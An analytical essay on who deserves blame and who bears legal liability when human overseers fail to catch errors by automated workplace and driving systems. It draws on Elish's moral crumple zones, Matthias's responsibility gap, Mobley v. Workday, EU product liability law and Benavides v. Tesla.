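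An overseer cannot act on alerts she never receives. At Citigroup, a separate team monitored trading for signs of market disorder, but the PRA found that a filter in its system hid 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team was not at fault for missing those 226, and the firm is responsible for the filter whatever the team did with the eight it did receive. The team did not send an email about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Whether that was a failure depends on how alarming the eight alerts looked without the rest.

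A driver might write to the delivery company to explain that he was in hospital on the day of the alleged theft, and the personnel department might file his letter where the reviewer never sees it. If she had no access to that file and no reason to think the letter existed, the company failed him and she did not, because it had the letter and could have sent it to her.

If an overseer's screen has a button marked "driver's statement" and she never presses it, she still counts as having had the information, as long as she had time to read it. Similarly, Vasquez failed to see Herzberg only because she was looking down. An overseer who says she did not know therefore has to show why she could not have found out.

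## Whether the overseer deserves the blame

An overseer can fail to intervene without deserving blame, because her employer may have given her a job that nobody could do well. The argument for excusing such overseers has three steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over it and knew enough to prevent it.
2. Many people whom employers assign to oversee automated systems have neither the control nor the knowledge.
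3. It is therefore unfair to blame them when the system causes harm.

The conclusion follows if the first two steps are true, but both need qualifying.

### Control and knowledge

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives three conditions for moral responsibility: the person must have helped cause the outcome, been able to weigh the options and decide, and had the relevant knowledge. But ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who causes a crash by running a red light is still responsible if she never learned the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. The first step should therefore require that the overseer knew, or should have known, enough to prevent the harm.

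Control also comes in degrees. In another of the chapter's examples, a soldier orders a drone to fire at a suspect whom it has misidentified because of a manufacturing defect. He bears some responsibility for the death, but less than if he had found the man himself and shot him with a pistol. An overseer who can reject a recommendation but sees only the evidence the software supplies is in a similar position. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers lose some of their independence when their judgement rests partly on how the system presents the case.

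The second step is hard to test, because the surveys of algorithmic management did not cover how much overseers know or can change. The delivery company's reviewer fits the description only in part. She cannot tell which of the files she glances at are wrong, but she can estimate how many are. In a five-day week she finds about five mistakes in the 50 files she checks properly, so about 15 of the 150 she barely reads are probably wrong too.

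She therefore knows little about any one of those 150 drivers but a good deal about how her approvals affect them as a group. Her ignorance is a better excuse for a single approval than for saying nothing for months.

### Taking the job and keeping quiet

People can be responsible for a harm they could not prevent at the time if they knowingly put themselves in that position. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates this with a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew that one was possible, could weigh that risk against his wish to drive, and chose to get in. The chapter concludes that he is responsible for the injury but leaves open whether anyone should punish him.

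Some overseers resemble this driver. Suppose the reviewer applied for her post, was told at the interview that she would have 12 minutes for each check that needed 45, and accepted because it paid more. She knew that innocent drivers would lose pay or work, and she could have stayed in her old job. If she then says nothing for a year, she deserves some blame for the penalties she approved, including those in files she had no time to read.

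The comparison with the driver who has epilepsy is much weaker if the overseer had no real choice about taking on the reviews. Suppose she is a payroll clerk whose manager adds them to her duties and tells her to do them or leave. She has rent to pay and no other job offer. The driver could have taken a bus, but her only alternative is to lose her income.

The chapter's condition about choice requires that a person can weigh things up and decide. The clerk can do that, and may weigh the drivers' interests against her rent very carefully, but this does not settle her case. If it were enough, a threat would never excuse anyone who had time to think about it. The condition also needs to require that she could reasonably have taken the alternative.

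What we can reasonably expect of the clerk depends on the harm as well as on what she could lose. Few people would excuse a technician who, fearing for his job, released a machine he knew was likely to kill someone. The clerk's case is harder to judge, because she protects her own livelihood by approving penalties that may end someone else's. She probably deserves little blame for staying in the job.

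Her silence is harder to excuse, because she usually has less to lose by speaking up than by resigning. She could tell her manager how many files she actually reads, or write "not checked" on the rest. If the company punishes people who complain, even this may be too risky, and most of the blame for her silence then belongs to the managers who made it dangerous to speak.

None of this reduces the company's responsibility. A manager who assigned an impossible workload is just as much to blame even if the reviewer accepted it, because blame is not a fixed amount that people divide between them.

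### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a technological system fails, a human operator who had limited control over the failure can take the blame, so that the operator's reputation suffers instead of the system's. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

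One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 am, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure, but it jammed open and let cooling water drain out. Backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

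The operators faced many alarms at once. They had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they had to infer it from an instrument linked to another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted, although no deaths were directly attributed to the accident.

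Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The president's commission on the accident found systemic problems, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points to decisions that received less attention. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Designers had built a control room that hid the facts the operators needed.

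Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that "human error" usually refers to the last person who touched the controls and seldom to the people who designed them. She does not establish how well other trained operators would have done with the same instruments. These operators deserve little or no blame if most others would also have shut off the pumps, and some blame if most would have recognised the leak. Even in the second case, the managers and designers still deserve their share.

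Overseers get blamed partly because of how institutions define a malfunction. Elish explains that US aviation authorities certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails because years of automated flying have left him out of practice, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have malfunctioned. An employer could reason the same way about the delivery company, since the software issued its recommendations on time and the reviewer had a "reject" button. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, makes the related claim that oversight rules can shield institutions.

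Overseers do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly, while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Investigators traced this to the software, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents, when journalists need an explanation before anyone has investigated.

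Wrongful dismissals seldom make the news on the day they happen, so her theory applies to them less directly. But a company that discovers one may still look first at whoever signed the approval form. The theory also needs careful application in cases like the Tempe crash, where the operator bore more than her share of the consequences compared with Uber but was partly to blame.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

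Elish assumes that designers and managers share control of the system and could answer for it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can answer for a system.

He starts from the usual division of responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who starts it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down a house because its owner left it next to a curtain, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Both rules depend on control, which the owner has over a normal candle because the instructions allow them to predict what it will do.

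When a machine keeps learning in use, it is harder to hold either its owner or its manufacturer responsible. Matthias describes an office lift that learns from the building's traffic and keeps adjusting where it waits. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's owner did not tell the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Some machines also learn by trial and error while they work, so their makers cannot prevent every mistake. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does, and that society must either stop using these machines or live with a responsibility gap.

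Matthias rejects human oversight as a solution because supervision does not work if the machine has better information than the person or acts too quickly. He also considers software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. A specialist could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but a clinic that had one would not need the software. Employers face a similar problem, because software that recommends penalties is much less appealing if the company has to employ enough people to check every recommendation properly.

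### Replies that someone chose the risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a loss of control does not necessarily create a responsibility gap. The driver with epilepsy, for example, is responsible even though he could not steer. The same reasoning applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. He cannot predict which civilians it will kill by mistake, but he knows that it may kill some, and he accepts responsibility for that risk by deciding to use it.

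At work, the employer usually makes this choice. A director at the delivery company who buys the software knows, or should find out, that it will sometimes recommend penalties for innocent drivers. He does not need to know which drivers. The software's designers are in a similar position if they sell it knowing how often it is wrong.

Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that manufacturers can be responsible for failing to warn buyers about a product's dangers. But he thinks statistics do not help decide who is responsible for a particular error, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not guarantee that this one will. The dispute therefore depends on whether knowing the rate of a harm is enough to make someone responsible for each instance of it.

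For dismissals, the critics have the better argument. A company that knows one recommendation in ten is wrong, and approves most recommendations unread, has chosen to penalise innocent people at roughly that rate. It would be odd to excuse the company because it could not say in advance who they would be. Employers often take risks they can describe only statistically, and we still blame a factory owner who removes the guards from a machine without knowing who will be injured.

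The chapter admits that, even with this reply, there may still be a gap in responsibility if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Suppose an update to the delivery company's software makes it treat drivers with a certain medical device as thieves, because the device interferes with their scanners. If the supplier and the company had tested the update as thoroughly as anyone could expect, nobody may deserve blame for the first wrongful penalty. But they would deserve blame for later ones if complaints had already revealed the pattern.

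The chapter also questions whether a gap would matter. Blame partly serves to prevent a repeat, but a programmer can often do that by correcting the software. Blame also affirms the victim's worth, which people can do in other ways. For a driver who lost his job, reinstatement and an apology might achieve more than finding a culprit. This argument is persuasive for a rare accident, but less so if the company saves money by leaving the fault alone, because someone then has to press the company to fix it.

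The Irish Times (2023) later reported Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### The wrong person or nobody

In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, people blame the overseer even though someone else deserves most of the blame. Matthias's responsibility gap concerns whom people could fairly blame, rather than whom they actually blame, and in such a gap nobody deserves it.

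The two ideas therefore call for different responses. If the delivery company sacks its reviewer over a wrongful dismissal that her workload made almost inevitable, the remedy is to look at the director who set the workload. If the medical device caused an error that nobody could have foreseen, nobody higher up the company deserves blame either. Matthias notes that society often spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes or insurance.

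An overseer can be blamed for something that was no one's fault. People who want a culprit may choose the overseer because nobody else seems responsible, and Elish describes operators as absorbing responsibility when there are gaps in it.

In a third situation, which is easy to confuse with a gap, several people are responsible and it is hard to determine their shares. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates this "problem of many hands" with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had built an unstable ship. Most harmful decisions by workplace software are probably of this kind. The supplier, the director and the reviewer can each blame the others, which makes it look as though nobody is responsible when all three may be.

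### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose designing systems so that gaps in responsibility do not arise. They developed the proposal for autonomous weapons but intend it to apply to other systems too. Like Matthias, they draw on an account of control by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, but they conclude that a highly autonomous machine can remain under human control.

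In their view, a person in the loop may lack control both because she has too little information and because other people control the parts of the process that matter more. For instance, the delivery company's reviewer can reject a file but cannot replace a faulty scanner or reduce the number of files.

They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
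- **Tracing:** it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person has to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them answerable for it.

Two hypothetical drivers with identical scan records show how tracking applies to the delivery company. One stole a parcel, and the other has a scanner that logs deliveries too early. The relevant moral reason is that the company should penalise only people who committed fraud, and the relevant fact is where each parcel went. The software recommends the same penalty for both, so it does not respond to the difference between them.

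The reviewer and the software form one system, so she can supply what the software lacks. When she checks a file against the van's location records, the result can change with the facts. She does this in ten cases a day. In the other 30, the result mostly does not change with the facts, so the arrangement satisfies the tracking condition for about a quarter of the drivers.

Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. The company's managers may care only about reducing theft at low cost, and the software may serve that aim very well. If the system only had to respond to the reasons managers actually have, a company indifferent to innocent drivers would meet the tracking condition. The condition protects workers only if "relevant moral reasons" include reasons that managers ought to have.

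Tracing gives a different result. Suppose the operations director read the supplier's test results, learned that one recommendation in ten is wrong and still appointed only one reviewer. He understood what the system does and chose how to use it, so the wrongful penalties trace back to him. They do not trace back to the reviewer in the same way, since she may never have seen the test results and did not decide how many reviewers there would be.

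Suppose nobody at the company asked how often the software is wrong, and the supplier never measured it. Tracing then fails because no one understands the system well enough, but this does not excuse the people involved. The director had a duty to ask before he let software recommend dismissals, and he can deserve blame for his ignorance, just as a motorist who doesn't know about red lights does.

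A company cannot solve the problem by naming someone responsible. If the director signs a statement accepting responsibility for every penalty, the drivers know who is answerable, but about three innocent drivers a day still receive a penalty. An accurate system is not enough either if nobody can explain it, because a penalized driver would have no one to question about the penalty.

### Whom people blame

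Experiments show how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should assign it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car.

When only the human or only the machine made an error, participants put more blame on the one that made it. When both made errors, such as when the car drove towards a pedestrian and the human did not brake, participants blamed the machine less. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology, and therefore the manufacturer. He suggested that regulators might have to correct for this.

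"Absolve" is rather strong for a result in which the machine receives less blame, and the experiment did not study real juries. It gives Elish's argument partial support. People did not automatically blame the human, which fits the Therac-25 case. But the machine received less blame when both it and the human made errors, and this is what usually happens in oversight failures: the system gets something wrong and the overseer misses it. If people judge dismissals in the same way, which the experiment did not test, a worker who learns that the reviewer approved a false accusation may become angrier with the reviewer than with the company that bought the software.

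Overseers also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people each supervised ten simulated drone flights. An alarm sounded when a flight ran into trouble, and ten seconds later the participant saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or blocked unsuitable ones, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights, but every action in the tenth led to a crash.

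Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those in any other group. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The group with one action also made better decisions in the first nine flights, while the other three groups did not differ significantly. In this experiment, the AI's restrictions improved safety only when they left the overseer no choice, and that was also when she felt less responsible.

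The findings about the AI are less clear. According to the study's abstract, participants' judgements of the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. The detailed results also show no difference for the developer, but ratings of the AI's responsibility differed significantly between the groups with one and six actions. Overall, participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible. Most philosophers would consider this a mistake, because software cannot deserve blame.

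The researchers measured how responsible people felt, which is poor evidence of how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, yet participants who had a choice of actions felt more responsible for it than those who had none. Some may have been thinking of earlier crashes, which people with more options had more chances to cause. But the result also suggests that appearing to have a choice can make people feel responsible even when their choice makes no difference.

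Employers could exploit this, even unintentionally. The study warns that designers may give overseers pseudo-choices so that the overseers keep feeling responsible. The delivery company's reviewer has two buttons for every file, "approve" and "reject", including the 30 files she has no time to judge. If one of those drivers turns out to be innocent, she may readily accept the blame, but her managers should not treat her feelings of guilt as proof that she deserves it.

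## Who is liable: overseer, employer or supplier

The driver who was wrongfully dismissed will rarely sue the delivery company's reviewer. His claim is normally against the company, which may then try to recover its costs from the reviewer or the software's supplier.

### The employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. Suppose a warehouse employee carelessly ignores an alarm and an automated forklift hits a visiting plumber. The warehouse company is liable to the plumber if he proves that the employee was careless and was doing her job at the time.

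This route depends on the operator's own fault. If she had 15 screens to watch and no attentive person could have noticed the alarm, she was not careless, so the company cannot be liable for her carelessness. The plumber can then rely on the company's own duty to take reasonable care, which includes hiring competent people, training and supervising them, and giving them a job they can do. A staffing plan that gave her 15 screens may be the best evidence that the company breached this duty.

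An injured colleague has fewer options than the plumber. In California, workers' compensation pays for his treatment and part of his wages whoever was at fault, but in return he generally cannot sue his employer or the operator for negligence. He can still sue the forklift's manufacturer.

Someone who loses a job usually does not have to show that anybody was careless. Laws on dismissal and discrimination place duties on the employer, so the employer is normally the defendant, no matter who approved the decision. Buying the software from another company does not change this. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law, has repeatedly warned employers that they may be liable for discriminatory results from a supplier's tool, according to National Law Review.

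British discrimination law partly departs from this pattern. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employee who discriminates against a colleague can be personally liable alongside the employer. She has a defence if the employer told her the act was lawful and she reasonably believed it. A manager who approves a biased shortlist because the personnel department assured her the software was fair might use that defence. By contrast, the California Supreme Court's decision in *Reno v. Baird* (1998) prevents workers from suing individual supervisors for discrimination, although they can sue them for harassment.

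### When the overseer has to pay

If an overseer carelessly injures someone, that person can usually sue her as well as the employer, but the employer has more money and better insurance. A greater danger for the overseer is that the employer pays the claim and then demands the money from her.

In England, the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover damages from a negligent employee in *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957). Lister, a lorry driver, reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company was vicariously liable, and its insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name. By three votes to two, the judges held that the son had broken an implied promise in his contract to take reasonable care, so he had to reimburse the company.

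British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims without evidence of collusion or wilful misconduct. This protects most employees in practice, but the rule is still law. An employer that paid for a wrongful dismissal out of its own funds could still try to use the rule against the manager who approved it.

German labour courts limit what an employee owes according to how badly she behaved. Suppose a reviewer earning €3,000 a month approves a dismissal that costs her employer €24,000:

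- For very slight negligence, such as misreading one digit in a long file, she pays nothing.
- For ordinary negligence, the court divides the loss between her and the employer. It considers her pay, how error-prone the work is, whether the employer could have insured the risk, and how the employer organised the job.
- For gross negligence, she normally pays everything, but the court can reduce the sum if it is far out of proportion to her wages.
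- If she intended the harm, she pays all of it.

German courts find intent, the last category, only if the reviewer intended the damage as well as the breach of duty. A reviewer who knowingly approves files without reading them, but trusts that they are correct, has therefore probably been grossly negligent. Her position is worse if she knows that some drivers are innocent and accepts that they will lose their jobs. The employer has to prove her fault, and an impossible workload would count against the employer when the court divides the loss.

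These limits apply only between the reviewer and her employer. Under German law, an outsider can claim the full loss from her, and she can then require the employer to cover its share. If the employer is insolvent, she may have to pay the full amount.

California gives employees more protection. Section 2802 of its Labor Code requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary losses they incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs, including reasonable legal costs. Employees cannot waive this right. Another section makes an employee liable to the employer for a "culpable degree of negligence", but wage rules bar deductions from pay for losses such as breakages or missing cash unless the employee was dishonest, wilful or grossly negligent.

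Section 2802 also covers employees who obey unlawful instructions, unless they believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. This exception could leave a well-trained reviewer less protected than a colleague who had never heard of SB 947. If she knows that SB 947 requires her to corroborate an accusation, but approves it unread because her manager tells her to, her employer can argue that she obeyed an order she believed to be illegal.

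| | Can the employer recover its loss from a careless overseer? | What happens if an outsider sues her? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Not for very slight negligence, partly for ordinary negligence, usually in full for gross negligence | The employer must cover the share that it should bear |
| California | Only for a "culpable degree of negligence" | The employer must cover necessary losses and legal costs, unless she obeyed an order she believed to be unlawful |
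| England | Yes in principle, but rarely in practice | The employer is usually liable as well, but no general statute entitles her to reimbursement |

### When the overseer can be disciplined

An employer that cannot recover money from an overseer may still be able to dismiss her. Most employment in California is "at will", so either side can end it at any time without giving a reason. The delivery company could therefore dismiss its reviewer over one wrong approval.

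A German employer would usually have to warn her before dismissing her for a careless mistake. An English tribunal would ask whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed her in the circumstances, provided she had worked there long enough to bring a claim. Her workload would count in her favour in both countries. An employer has a stronger case if she broke a clear rule she could easily have followed. The nine test operators whom Uber dismissed before the Tempe crash had used their phones while supervising a car. That is much easier to judge than whether a reviewer should have doubted a scan log.

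SB 947 gives a Californian reviewer some protection, because she is an employee too. The enacted text on GovBuddy bars an employer from dismissing, demoting or suspending any employee for alleging a violation of the law or cooperating with an investigation, so the company may not punish her for complaining that she is approving dismissals without corroborating them. It could still dismiss her for slow work, and she would have to argue that this was a pretext. But if the company relied primarily on software that scores her speed, SB 947 would also require a person to corroborate her dismissal.

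### Suing the supplier as the employer's agent

A supplier has no contract with the workers its software assesses, which makes it harder for them to bring claims against it. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns a way round this problem.

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, claims that the software rejected him 80 to 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. In his complaint, he described a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

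Judge Rita Lin decided in 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency, but she allowed Mobley to argue that it was its customers' agent. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that US discrimination statutes include an employer's agent in their definition of "employer". A company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they would traditionally perform themselves. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* reports that the judge found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates. If Mobley proves this, Workday can be liable under these statutes even though he never applied to work there.

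According to Akin Gump, the ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. Workday denies that the software decides anything. The company told The Spokesman-Review (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*) that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its tools have human oversight "at their core".

The supplier's defence therefore depends partly on how its customers' recruiters use the software. It is hard to argue that employers delegated the decision to Workday if their recruiters read the applications and often depart from the software's ranking, but Mobley's argument is much stronger if the recruiters never see the applicants the software rejects. If a supplier advertises how much of a recruiter's work its product can replace, plaintiffs may later quote the advertisement against it.

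The Spokesman-Review reports that Judge Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims mainly allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 she conditionally certified the age claims as a collective action, which could include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). This lets people with similar claims join the case, though a judge can still break up the group later.

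Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Judge Lin let the claims proceed anyway. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can still raise it on appeal after a final judgment, so the age claims could still fail.

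Press reports have sometimes made rulings in *Mobley v. Workday* sound more decisive than they were. Bussing found the coverage of the 6 March 2026 order puzzling, read the order herself, and concluded that it changed little (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*).

The order of 22 June 2026 matters more for suppliers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday argued it could be liable under California's discrimination law only if its customers were. Judge Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that a company carrying out an employer's regulated activities can be directly liable for its own conduct. The company in *Raines* was a medical provider that screened applicants for employers.

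A worker can therefore sue the supplier without first winning against the employer. The same order lets applicants outside California use the state's law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. But Judge Lin rejected some additions to the lawsuit, including a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools on its own applicants.

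These rulings decide which claims can go forward, and none finds that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The theory also depends on discrimination statutes that extend to agents, so it would not help a driver dismissed because of a faulty scanner that affected every group equally.

SB 947 defines "employer" to include anyone who "directly or indirectly" controls another person's wages, hours or working conditions. A prosecutor could argue that a supplier does this through its software and is therefore liable as an employer. But the definition fits a labour contractor better than a company that recommends penalties and leaves the employer to impose them.

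### Contracts between employer and supplier

Software contracts often make the customer responsible for decisions based on the output, disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, and cap what the supplier must pay, for example at one year's fees.

Suppose the delivery company operates in Italy, where a court that finds a dismissal void must award at least five months' pay. If the overseer approves the dismissal of 30 drivers in a single day without reading the decisions, and a court finds the dismissals void, the company owes the drivers at least €300,000 if each earned €2,000 a month. A supplier that charges €60,000 a year and has capped its liability at that amount would cover no more than a fifth of the cost.

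The company might recover even less if it breached its contract with the supplier. Some contracts require the customer to have a qualified person check each recommendation before acting on it. If the company agreed to this and then gave its reviewer one minute per file, the supplier could argue that the company's breach caused the loss. Before signing, the company should have worked out how many reviewers it would need to comply.

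These clauses bind only the two companies. Workday could not defeat Mobley's claim with a contract in which an employer accepted all responsibility, although the contract might let it recover some of its costs from that employer.

Contracts can also secure information the employer will need later. The lawyer quoted in Avvenire advises Italian companies to revise their agreements with software suppliers so that the companies can explain decisions to employees in time. A company that cannot find out which data led to an accusation will struggle to defend a dismissal based on it, whatever the contract's financial terms.

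### What EU product liability law covers

EU law gives an injured person a more direct claim against the supplier. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

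The new directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes. It covers the destruction or corruption of data, except data used even partly for professional purposes. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves.

An operator whose hand is crushed by an automated press can claim against its manufacturer, but a driver who loses only his wages cannot. If the driver develops clinical depression after a false accusation, he could argue that he has suffered psychological harm. He would still have to show that the software was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts may hesitate to treat a wrong accusation as a safety defect, so this claim is uncertain.

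The injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

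The directive also prevents the manufacturer from paying less because someone else contributed to the harm. If the press lacked a safety sensor and a supervisor ignored a warning light, the injured operator can recover the full loss from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may seek a contribution from the employer for the supervisor's mistake if national law allows it.

The European Commission had also planned to make fault-based claims about AI, which can include discrimination claims, easier to prove. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Workers with purely financial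 losses must therefore rely on national law, discrimination law or the GDPR.

### A jury divides the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a private motorist, shows how a court can divide liability between a human supervisor and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

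In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, as Parameter's *Tesla (TSLA) Stock* reports, and McGee 67% responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to the commonly cited figure of about $243 million.

McGee was plainly careless, and he had already settled with the victims. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury still decided Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make him inattentive. A manufacturer can therefore share liability for an overseer's lapse if its choices made the lapse more likely.

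Tesla's best argument is that McGee's behaviour would have caused the crash in any car. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and found that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal.

Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, so the percentages are not yet final. In September 2026 the victims' side argued that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla again urged the court to set the verdict aside and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

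The punitive damages may be easier to challenge than the finding of fault. Florida law generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. If the court counts only Tesla's share of those damages, the cap is about $128 million and Tesla's total bill falls to roughly $170 million. If it counts the full $129 million, the $200 million punitive award is within the limit.

Florida defendants generally pay only their own share of the compensation. If McGee had been penniless and uninsured, the victims might never have recovered his 67%. An employed overseer usually has a solvent employer that is vicariously liable for her share. If McGee had been driving for work, the jury's percentages would mainly have determined how his employer and Tesla split the compensation.

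### One driver's claim in California

A faulty scanner records a parcel as delivered while it is still in the driver's van, and the delivery company dismisses him for stealing it. The reviewer approves the dismissal after one minute. The driver earned $4,000 a month in California and needs ten months to find a similar job, so he loses $40,000 in wages.

He can report the company to the Labor Commissioner under SB 947. The company must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it complied with the law, which is difficult because the reviewer spent only a minute on his file. The $500 civil penalty does not compensate him. He cannot sue under SB 947 himself, although the bill as introduced would have let him, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*.

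The Commissioner might be able to reinstate a worker whose dismissal lacked corroboration. CDF Labor Law (2026) lists reinstatement among the remedies. The enacted text refers to the procedure for retaliation complaints, in which the Commissioner can order reinstatement, but it does not clearly extend that remedy to a worker dismissed without corroboration and without retaliation.

To recover the $40,000, he needs a separate claim:

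| Claim | Against | What decides it | What he could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The company | Whether it had promised to dismiss only for good cause, and whether it investigated properly | Lost pay |
| Discrimination | The company, and perhaps the supplier | Whether the software disproportionately harmed a protected group he belongs to | Lost pay, compensation for distress, possibly punitive damages, and legal fees |
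| Dismissal against public policy | The company | Whether SB 947 expresses a fundamental public policy | Lost pay, compensation for distress and possibly punitive damages |
| Defamation | The company, and perhaps the reviewer | Whether someone passed on the false accusation with malice | Compensation for harm to his reputation |

The contract claim fails if the employee was employed at will. If the company had promised to dismiss only for good cause, the test under *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998) would be whether it honestly and reasonably concluded that he stole the parcel, after an appropriate investigation in which he could respond. The company would not have to prove that he stole it. A one-minute check with no chance to respond would probably fail that test. If the reviewer had spent 45 minutes on the file, heard the employee's account and still been misled, the employee might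 lose even though he was innocent.

To prove discrimination, he would need evidence about other drivers too. Suppose the software mainly flagged drivers at a depot where most staff came from one ethnic group. Statistics could establish a disparate impact, and the company would then have to show that business necessity justified the practice. California's regulations on automated systems and employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, also require employers to keep relevant records for four years, which could help him obtain the figures. He could also try to sue the supplier under *Raines* and the *Mobley* rulings, but he would first have to show that the company had delegated its decisions to the software.

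The public policy claim is untested. His lawyer could argue that SB 947 protects the public from arbitrary automated dismissals, and that courts already let workers sue when a dismissal violates a fundamental policy found in a statute. The company would reply that the legislature removed the right to sue from the bill and that a court should not put it back.

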